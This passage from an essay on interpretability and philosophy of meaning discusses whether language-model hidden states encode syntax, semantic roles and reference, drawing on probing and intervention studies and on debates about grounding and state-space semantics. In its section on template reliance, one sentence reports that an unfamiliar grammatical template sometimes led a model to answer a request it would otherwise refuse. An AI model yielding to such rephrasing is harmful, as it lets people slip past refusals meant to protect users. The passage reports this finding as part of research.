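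The semantic block also predicted activity in the human brain's language regions better than the syntactic block did, which is some evidence for content. The original vectors predicted it best. Saha and colleagues note that the paraphrases often shared many words, so the semantic block's success is less surprising than the syntactic block's.

### The part that neither average explains

Acevedo and colleagues also calculated how much of a sentence's vector lies along each centroid. The share of the squared length is the square of the cosine:

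$$\text{share}=\frac{(\mathbf{X}_i\cdot\mathbf{S}_i)^2}{|\mathbf{X}_i|^2\,|\mathbf{S}_i|^2}$$

In the two-number example above, the share is 0.64. Before calculating the shares, they subtracted the average of all the sentence vectors so that a component common to every vector would not count. They also adjusted the two centroids so that no part counted twice.

The syntactic share was larger in the first layers and the semantic share in the central ones. Together they peaked at about 40 percent, in the central layers. Some of the unexplained remainder is probably syntax and semantics that a simple average cannot capture. Acevedo and colleagues also suggest that the vectors carry much information that is not strictly linguistic.

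They followed the shares in another model, Pythia-6.9b, as it trained. The syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, while the semantic share built up later. Padovani and colleagues had described meaning as emerging before syntax, based on a verb test and an agreement test. The order evidently depends on what a researcher counts as meaning and syntax.

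Information can still be readable when its share is small. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify speakers from the top layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, although speaker identity contributed very little to reconstructions of those layers.

### The same words with the roles reversed

So far, "content" has included almost anything that survives paraphrase and translation. A model could match the baker sentence to its paraphrase just because both are about bread, a baker and a nurse, without representing who sold the bread to whom.

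Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, designed a stricter test. They made four variations of each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". Either person could plausibly save the other, so only the grammar shows who saved whom. They compared the sentences' final-layer vectors in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon (8 billion weights), and asked 117 people to rate how similar the sentences were.

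| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Structure | Closeness in all four models | Closeness in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same | 1st | joint last |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different | 2nd | joint 1st |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same | 3rd | joint 1st |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | different | 4th | joint last |

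People grouped the sentences by who saved whom. The models put the reversed sentence closest to the original, even though it describes the opposite event. They also placed both sentences with the original nouns and verbs ahead of the close synonym, so word choice apparently mattered more than structure or roles.

The passive sentence is also longer because it adds "was" and "by", while the reversed one has exactly the same words as the original. Some of the apparent sensitivity to structure may therefore be sensitivity to length and function words. That would not support the view that closeness reflects meaning, since the roles would still have little influence on overall closeness.

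A measure of overall closeness could miss information that only a few hidden units carry. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained a classifier to tell from the hidden units whether two sentences had the same roles, then tested it on structures left out of training. Its accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was highest for a layer of GPT-2, where it averaged about 63 percent but ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on the structures.

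Information about who did what was much clearer in BERT's attention heads, which control how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words. A single head was enough for 79 percent accuracy. In most of the structures, verbs in that head drew more on the person acting than on the person acted upon. So BERT can work out who did what, but a researcher who looked only at clusters of hidden states would underestimate this ability, because the distances between sentence vectors hardly reflect it.

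This also explains why both sets of results can be right. DeepSeek-V3's central layers bring paraphrases together, but Acevedo and colleagues did not compare paraphrases with sentences that use the same words but reverse the roles. That comparison would be easy to add and would show whether a much larger model does better than the four that Denning and colleagues tested.

### Readable information that a model may not use

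A successful probe or nearby vectors show that a hidden layer contains information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden layer and see whether the output changes, or at least compare what they can read from the layer with what the model does.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes on 32 models to recover the links between words in a sentence, and tested the same models on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Across models, probe accuracy did not significantly predict the overall BLiMP score. It did predict performance on one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to. But this may be a coincidence, because a control probe with no syntactic task could also correlate with part of that test.

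On individual sentences, a probe's success in finding the crucial link, such as the one from subject to verb, matched the model's success only 40 to 60 percent of the time. Differences between models were often small on these tests, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Still, a high probe score is a poor substitute for testing what a model does.

Direct interventions give stronger evidence. Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained small networks on nested brackets such as "([{}])" in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026). To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read two structural facts from the hidden states: how many brackets were open and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting.

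Removing the directions that carried these facts had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing random directions instead of the distance directions did more damage, so the method could reduce accuracy. By contrast, blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link.

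They found something similar for English subject-verb agreement. Another small network was more than 99 percent accurate, but blocking its single attention link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. These networks had only two layers, and both tasks depend on finding one earlier item, which suits a single attention link unusually well. Further tests also suggested that the attention step uses the readable directions to some extent.

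*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws a similar distinction using sparse autoencoders, the method Hardy and Padó used to look for grammar detectors. Removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model often changed the model's output, while removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behavior.

### When answers follow the template

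Do models ever act on structural similarity, then? Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that they can, at least when the training data tie a grammatical template to a subject area. They call such a tie spurious when a template τ is much more common within one area *d* than in the data as a whole:

$$P(\tau\mid d)\gg P(\tau)$$

They built this tie into a training set of 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sequence of part-of-speech tags. The wording was deliberately vague. Country prompts stated only that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something, and the model had to supply the country. They then further trained open OLMo-2 models on these examples.

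In the tests, they kept the template and changed the words. Some prompts used synonyms, some used antonyms, and some used random words with the same tags, such as "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". Others were paraphrases, which kept the meaning and changed the template. They also tried each type of prompt with a template that belonged to a different area. The table gives the range of accuracy across models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights:

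| Words in the prompt | Template from the right area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase | 53–84% | 44–63% |

The models scored 41 to 54 percentage points lower on templates borrowed from another area, even when they had seen the exact wording in training. Substituting antonyms barely changed their scores. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

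The models' low scores on the random-word prompts limit that conclusion. Those prompts keep the full sequence of tags, so a model that responded only to the sequence should have answered them well. The models must also have relied on familiar wording, including small words such as "is" and "with" that the random-word prompts replaced.

The antonym prompts may not have reversed the meaning, either. The country prompt replaced "have" with "lack" and "association" with "detachment", and lacking a detachment from something is roughly the same as being associated with it. A cleaner test would change only one of the two words.

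It is also hard to treat the answers as mistakes, because the wording was so vague that the template was often the only clue to which fact to give. In one example, a prompt about the United Kingdom used the country template, and the model answered "England" where the researchers expected "London". A person who had studied the same training examples might have done the same. The experiment clearly shows that answers can follow a template, but not that models ignore meaning when the prompt states plainly which fact to give.

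Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in ordinary instruction data, where each task comes with a fixed set of templates. OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on these data, labeled the sentiment of short messages. With synonyms, its accuracy was 85 percent on familiar templates and 48 percent on others. With antonyms, the figures were 46 and 33 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 to 36 percent with synonyms, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained on the same data, and Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative. They also report that an unfamiliar template sometimes led a model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

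These drops are harder to interpret than the first set. The researchers could not see which templates went with which examples in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording. A template that worked once will probably work again with synonyms for many reasons, so some of the fall from 85 to 48 percent would appear even if no template were tied to a subject. OLMo-2-7B also did much worse with antonyms than with synonyms here, so word meanings evidently had some effect in real instructions.

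### Moving a word to another role

Interventions can also show a model using structure to get the meaning right. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether hidden vectors keep track of which word fills which role. Simply adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would not do this, because "dogs chase cats" would give the same sum. They used a formula that first combines each word with its role:

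$$\mathbf{E}=W\Big(\sum_i\mathbf{f}_i\otimes\mathbf{r}_i\Big)+\mathbf{b}$$

Here **f**ᵢ is a vector for a word, **r**ᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The product for "cats" as a subject therefore differs from the product for "cats" as an object.

They began with the vectors that seven language models produce at the period after a sentence. For simple sentences such as "The captain helped the baker", a separate network could rebuild the whole sentence from that one vector without error. The formula imitated the vectors well enough for the same network to rebuild the sentences from the imitations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied a similar formula to sentences like "The actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 60 percent of the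 variation in the vectors of three language models. That is more than the two centroids explained in DeepSeek-V3, but every sentence in their study had the same pattern, which makes the task far easier.

This need not conflict with the finding that sentence vectors carry little information about who did what. In these simple sentences the first noun is always the one acting, so word order is enough to identify it. When McCoy and colleagues used sentences with more varied structures, each word's position counted from both ends described the vectors much better than its grammatical role did. The vector at the period seems to preserve mainly the words and their order. A model could still work out the roles from these when a task requires it, which would fit the evidence from BERT's attention heads.

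Because another network did the rebuilding, these tests could not show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested a language model, GPT-OSS, on tasks it carries out itself, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. At every layer, they replaced its vectors for the input with vectors from the formula, and its answers stayed largely the same.

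They also edited the vectors representing "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", changing the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The network then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Distances between sentence vectors could not have shown this, since the two sentences contain the same words. The edit is direct evidence that the network uses the link between a word and its role, and here changing the grammatical role also changes who is clever.

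## What would count as shared meaning in a network that sees only text

Elman called Jay McClelland's comparison of the network's task to learning a language from the radio humorous but "entirely accurate". After enough broadcasts, a listener with a perfect memory and only a foreign station to learn from could know the whole distributional profile of the local word for "cookie", including the verbs it follows, and still not know what a cookie is. The profile hypothesis and the meaning hypothesis differ on whether this listener knows any of what the word means. People can agree about every branch of the cluster tree and still disagree about the listener, so another cluster analysis won't help settle the question.

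Elman's position is less clear than the radio comparison suggests. Elman says that the network does not know the content of its categories, but also writes that activation patterns, like the named symbols in older computer models, "refer to other things". If so, something must make the pattern for "cookie" refer to cookies rather than to anything else.

### One network, two subjects

Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, argue that the patterns in a hidden layer cannot by themselves give its states meaning. They accept that training gives the layer a structure that mirrors the structure of its input. But that structure is non-arbitrary only in relation to the input codes, not to the things the codes stand for. If someone interprets the codes differently, the supposed content of the hidden states changes too. They discuss the problem at greater length in *Connectionism, Learning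 and Meaning* (1992).

The small corpus of eight sentences about dogs and cats makes this easy to see. Suppose a network has learned it, and somebody then finds a second key to the input codes:

| Input code | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | Anna |
| 2 | cat | Ben |
| 3 | eats | reads |
| 4 | chases | phones |
| 5 | bread | novels |
| 6 | cake | poems |

"Dog eats bread" becomes "Anna reads novels", and "cat chases dog" becomes "Ben phones Anna". All eight sentences still more or less make sense. The weights, the hidden states and the tree do not change, but the branch someone labeled "foods" now holds things to read.

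The nonsense-token argument changed the names and kept the things. Here the codes stay the same and the things change. The network connects codes to hidden states, and the key connects codes to things:

$$\text{hidden state}\;\xleftarrow{\;\text{network}\;}\;\text{code}\;\xrightarrow{\;\text{key}\;}\;\text{thing}$$

Nothing on the left depends on the right-hand arrow, so no measurement of the hidden layer can favor one key over the other.

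A second key is easier to find for a corpus of six words than it would be for real text. Finding one that turned most of Wikipedia into sensible sentences about some other subject would be very hard, and perhaps nobody could do it. A defender of text-only meaning can reasonably say that a large enough corpus leaves only one sensible interpretation. But the person who judges which interpretation is sensible already knows what the world is like. And the argument requires only that nothing inside the network rule out the second interpretation, whether or not that interpretation is sensible.

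Christiansen and Chater connect this with semantic externalism, the doctrine that meaning depends on an agent's relation to its environment and not on the agent's internal properties alone. Those who hold that meanings are entirely in the head have to explain how categories in the head came to match categories of things in the world. Christiansen and Chater doubt that this can be explained without bringing in reference. Their argument fits Thornton's conclusion that cluster analyses mainly describe the training environment, which for a network like Elman's consists of words.

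### Meaning as correlation

One way to tie a hidden state to the world is to say that it means whatever it correlates with. In a text-only network, the state for "dog" appears whenever the network receives the code for "dog", and the network never encounters an actual dog. By this standard, the state means the *word* "dog", and the skeptical colleague from the opening dispute is almost entirely right.

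The natural remedy is to give the network a camera as well as text. The Anna interpretation is much less plausible for a network that reads "dog" while its camera points at dogs. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that symbols need grounding in something other than more symbols, and proposed networks that learn to connect sensory input with category names. In *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition* (1992), he suggested that the "warping" of similarity space may contribute to grounding, so he too gave the geometry of a network's states a role.

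Christiansen and Chater answer that the camera doesn't remove the difficulty, because people make mistakes. Someone walking at night may mistake a pattern of shadows for a person. If a state in the walker's head means whatever it correlates with, it should mean "person or pattern of shadows", since it occurs in the presence of both. But then the walker was right about the shadows. An account on which nobody can ever be wrong fails to explain how the state could mean just "person".

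They consider two repairs. The first fixes the meaning during a learning period, when a teacher corrects every mistake, and allows errors only afterward. But a finite set of examples fits many concepts. "Person", "person or pattern of shadows" and "person not in camouflage" could all fit every example in the lessons. Only the learner's responses to new cases separate these concepts, and those responses include the errors that the repair was meant to set aside.

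The second repair counts only clear cases, such as people seen in daylight. This assumes that the concept is "person". If it were "person or pattern of shadows", night would be a better time to test it, because such shadows are hard to find at noon. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they conclude that nobody can identify the clear cases without first specifying the concept.

So sensory input does not automatically supply meaning, and the contrast between "ungrounded" text models and "grounded" image models is less simple than it looks. But sensors do make a difference. Text ties the network's states to words, while a camera ties them to people and shadows, and confusing a person with a shadow is at least a mistake about the world. Christiansen and Chater say only that grounding through neural networks has to meet these challenges, not that it is impossible.

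They also report that Harnad regarded grounding as a separate, empirical problem. They reply that finding out what a particular state means requires a theory of what it is for a state to mean anything. The same reply applies to the hope that a larger network or a better clustering method will settle whether clusters are semantic.

### Position in a space of activations

The philosopher Paul Churchland instead looked for content in the relations among the states themselves. On this view, often called state-space semantics, a concept is a location in a space of possible activations, and nearby locations have similar content. He illustrated this with a space for faces, simplified to three dimensions, in which similar faces lie close together. If Churchland is right, the closeness of "dog" and "cat" in Elman's hidden layer is itself their similarity in meaning.

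Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list some evidence that concepts lie in a space with distances between them. Such a space would explain why different people give similar answers when asked how alike two things are, why people recognize a word faster after a related word, and why they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had no way to compare one person's space with another's. Two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space, but two networks may have different numbers of hidden units and different weights. Unit 7 in one does not correspond to unit 7 in the other. Matching dimensions by meaning would require knowing when two dimensions mean the same thing, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

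Beliefs cause a similar problem. In an example from Fodor and Lepore's *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), one person thinks of Nebraska as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara, so the first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. Churchland's notation doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this problem, which Fodor and Lepore call the collateral information problem and trace to people's different histories.

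Both objections stem from a worry about holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. What a person means by "dog" would then depend on what they mean by "lightbulb". Fodor and Lepore think this would make communication and language learning impossible, since no two people agree about everything.

### Comparing distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a concept's relations to other concepts determine its content, but deny that the spaces are impossible to compare. Two networks need not have the same dimensions. They need only place the same things at the same relative distances. For *m* inputs, each network gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, and the similarity of networks *X* and *Y* is the correlation between the two lists:

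$$s(X,Y)=r\big(\{\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\;\{\lVert\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or rescaling a space does not change the result. The comparison of language models on Jabberwocky sentences used a closely related measure.

Take the made-up network with three hidden units from the start, and a second one with two units that places "dog" at (0.9, 0.1), "cat" at (0.8, 0.1), "eat" at (0.1, 0.8) and "chase" at (0.2, 0.8):

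| Pair | Three-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| dog, eat | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| dog, chase | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| cat, eat | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| cat, chase | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| eat, chase | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The correlation is 0.998, although the networks have no dimension in common.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave the measured light at 12 wavelengths as decimals. One encoding rewrote those measurements as binary digits, and another as bell-shaped bumps of activity. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, one digit per input unit. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting each from different random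 weights. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used all 61 of the original measurements in the real encoding.

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and bump encodings with each other | above 0.8 |
| Any of those three with the sequential encoding | somewhat lower |
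| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the number of hidden units made little difference, which addresses the concern about different numbers of dimensions. Distances between hidden states correlated only weakly with distances between inputs (0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one), so the hidden layers were not just copying their inputs.

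The evidence about different "species" is weaker. The real and bump encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6, so some of their later agreement was already in the inputs. The sequential encoding differed most from the others and agreed with them least after training. Even that encoding carried information about color, because the list was ordered by color, starting with the reds and then the yellows. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably explains the 0.3. They conclude that individuals with different sense organs "may" represent the world in similar ways, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

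All the networks also learned to give the same five color names. If two networks each mapped all examples of a color to a single point, with the five points equally far apart, they would correlate perfectly, whatever they had learned about light. Much of the high correlation could therefore come from the shared labels. But the low correlation between the real and sequential encodings shows that shared labels don't always produce a high correlation.

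### What distances leave open

Fodor and Lepore object that Churchland confused two kinds of space when he adopted the color experiment as an answer to them. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as being heavy or being alive. The experiment might explain how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but it leaves open whether similar brain states have similar content.

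Their example is a person whose concept of a rock has only three dimensions: hardness, color and weight. A second person agrees on all three but also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet few people would say the two have the same concept.

The example is a stronger objection to fitting one space inside another, which is how Fodor and Lepore read Churchland, than to comparing distances. If the second person thinks rocks are alive, then "rock" should lie nearer to "turtle" in that person's space, and the correlation should fall. But it might fall very little, because any one word is involved in only 28 of the 406 distances among 29 words, or about 7 percent. Two networks could place "rock" very differently and still have a high overall correlation. Comparing a word's distances separately would be a better test of whether two networks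 share its meaning.

The method also requires matching each point in one network with a point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the input that produced it. This is harmless in the color experiment, because every network responded to the same physical samples. For text, the match depends partly on the labels. In the four-word example, pairing "dog" with "eat" and "cat" with "chase", and vice versa, still gives a correlation of 0.998, so the distances alone cannot be used to distinguish the nouns from the verbs. A network that learned about Anna and Ben would likewise perfectly match one that learned about dogs and cats, if the words were paired by their input codes. Because relative distance captures what the Anna and dog interpretations have in common, it cannot be used to choose between them.

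Explanations of why two systems have similar distances also need caution. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that representational similarity analysis, the family of methods to which these comparisons belong, can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism when researchers compare primate vision with that of deep neural networks.

Fodor and Lepore have a more basic objection, which applies directly to clusters. They argue that even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would not be a theory of meaning. Such a theory has to specify what words apply to, because that determines when a sentence is true, and similarity is too loose to specify this. For example, dogs resemble cats in many respects, but the sentence "dogs are cats" is false.

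This is a good reason not to treat "these two words are in the same branch" as a statement of what either word means. The imprecision comes from describing the vectors by their neighbors, and it matters less for the network, which gives "dog" and "cat" different vectors and can treat them differently.

### Meaning made of relations between words

Other writers think that relations among words are most of what meaning is. Borchmann (2025) defends this position in *Language Models Model Language*, drawing on the linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything people say and write. Borchmann argues that a language model can use "justice" correctly if it masters the relations between that word and "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. We trust a calculator's answer without asking whether it knows what "1+2" means. On Borchmann's view, as on Sahlgren's view of distributional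 representations, the meaning hypothesis adds little or nothing to the profile hypothesis.

The relational view easily handles words for things that don't exist. A theory based on correlation with the world has trouble with "unicorn", because there are no unicorns for a hidden state to correlate with. Harnad builds the word's meaning from words that do have instances, such as "horse" and "horn". Christiansen and Chater object that this seems to require every word to have a definition. Otherwise, one could learn that a thing exists just by noticing that its name has no definition. The relational view avoids this problem because a word's profile is not a definition. "Unicorn" occurs near "horn", "myth" and "forest", and those associations may be nearly all there is to know about it.

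The relational view is least convincing for words like "dog" and "cookie", which appear in the clusters that began the dispute. Mańczak argued that most words can be defined by other words, but that some meanings must be taken as self-evident, like axioms in mathematics. Borchmann quotes this with approval and still considers a demand for grounded meaning misguided. Yet the words that need no definition are presumably those that people learn by seeing and handling things, and nearly all of Elman's nouns are of that kind. The relational view would be easier to defend for "justice" and "equality", which the 1990 tree did not contain.

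Fodor and Lepore ask Churchland a related question. If contact with red things gives the basic term "red" its meaning, why shouldn't contact with dogs give "dog" its meaning? The question also applies to Mańczak's position, because anyone who allows such links for some words needs a reason to deny them to the rest.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, proposes use rather than relations as the test. A five-year-old can speak competently without being able to draw a grammatical tree, and Lupyan thinks we should likewise judge language models by what they do with language. Lupyan sees their success as vindicating the program of learning language through prediction that Elman helped to start. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 and adults each tried to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with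 raisins", and people rated the two sets about equally meaningless. Models without later fine-tuning could produce "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write anything truly meaningless.

If use is the test of meaning, clusters are at best indirect evidence. Elman's network used "cookie" only to predict the next word, and its cluster tree doesn't show how limited that use was. A modern model that answers questions and follows instructions about cookies passes a much harder test, regardless of how its hidden layers are organized.

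### Whether form alone can give reference

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, is the best-known statement of the opposing view. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intentions behind them, which are usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation.

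Their thought experiment is close to McClelland's radio. Two people on separate islands write to each other through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistics of their messages and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

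This has held up poorly as a prediction about what text-only training can achieve, since language models now give sensible answers to such questions. Lupyan would say those answers are what matters. But Bender and Koller could keep their definition and say that giving good advice about bears does not require reference to bears, just as a book can contain good advice without knowing anything. Better performance can settle only part of the dispute over the octopus, because the rest is about what the word "meaning" means.

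Externalism also offers a reply about reference. A child who has only read about aardvarks can still refer to them, because the word reached the child through writers who were in touch with people who had seen some. If that connection is enough for the child, a model trained on the same books might inherit it too. The comparison is imperfect because the child can see other animals and means to use the word as the writers did, and it is unclear whether a model does anything equivalent.

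On this externalist reply, clusters alone would not show whether a network refers to anything. In the speech to children that Huebner and Willits used, parents were often talking about real cookies. Elman's sentences came from a program that chose codes at random, so nobody was talking about anything. Even if the two corpora had somehow produced identical trees, the first network might refer to cookies while the second did not, because of where their words came from.

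### Comparing text with the senses

Even if a tree cannot show reference, researchers can measure how much of the world's structure a network learns from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings on the same scales. Agreement was highest for features that have little to do with the body, lower for sensory features, and lowest for features that concern movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people's ratings on the visual scales.

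The high agreement supports the relational view for a good part of word meaning. The decline supports the view that text leaves something out, and it occurs where proponents of that view would expect. But it does not show that the missing part is reference. People may write less about how it feels to kick a ball, in which case more text about such experiences would help. The models with visual training also differed from the others in ways besides their exposure to images. The ratings are model outputs, so the study is only indirect evidence about hidden-layer clusters.

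The circle of months is more direct evidence that vectors learned from text can match a fact about the world, since the order around the circle is the order of the calendar. It also shows the limits of relations alone. If the circle were perfectly even, one could rotate the months by any number of places, or reverse their order, without changing any distance between them. There are 24 such arrangements, and only one puts every name on the right month. Other words narrow the choice, since "snow" lies near "December". But snow falls in July in New Zealand, so a reader who shifted every month by six places could make sense of that too. A mention of Christmas would rule out that reading.

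Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers turned this into an experiment in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025). They took vectors for categories from language models and vectors for pictures from vision models, and tried to work out which category went with which pictures without any examples of the right pairing. In its simplest form, the task is to find the pairing π that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

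$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\left(D^{\text{text}}_{ij}-D^{\text{image}}_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

Ten categories can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and a random pairing gets one category right on average. For many sets of categories, matching by distances alone did much better than chance.

This is the best evidence here for the relational view of concrete words, because it doesn't need the labels that Laakso and Cottrell had to assume. If "dog" has a different place among words from "cat" and "truck", and dogs have a matching place among pictures, another way of pairing the words with the pictures no longer fits equally well. But Schnaus and colleagues also developed a way to select sets of categories that were likely to match well, so the result does not extend to every set of ten nouns. The text narrowed down which of the supplied pictures "dog" could go with, but a network with only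 the text would have had nothing to match the word to.
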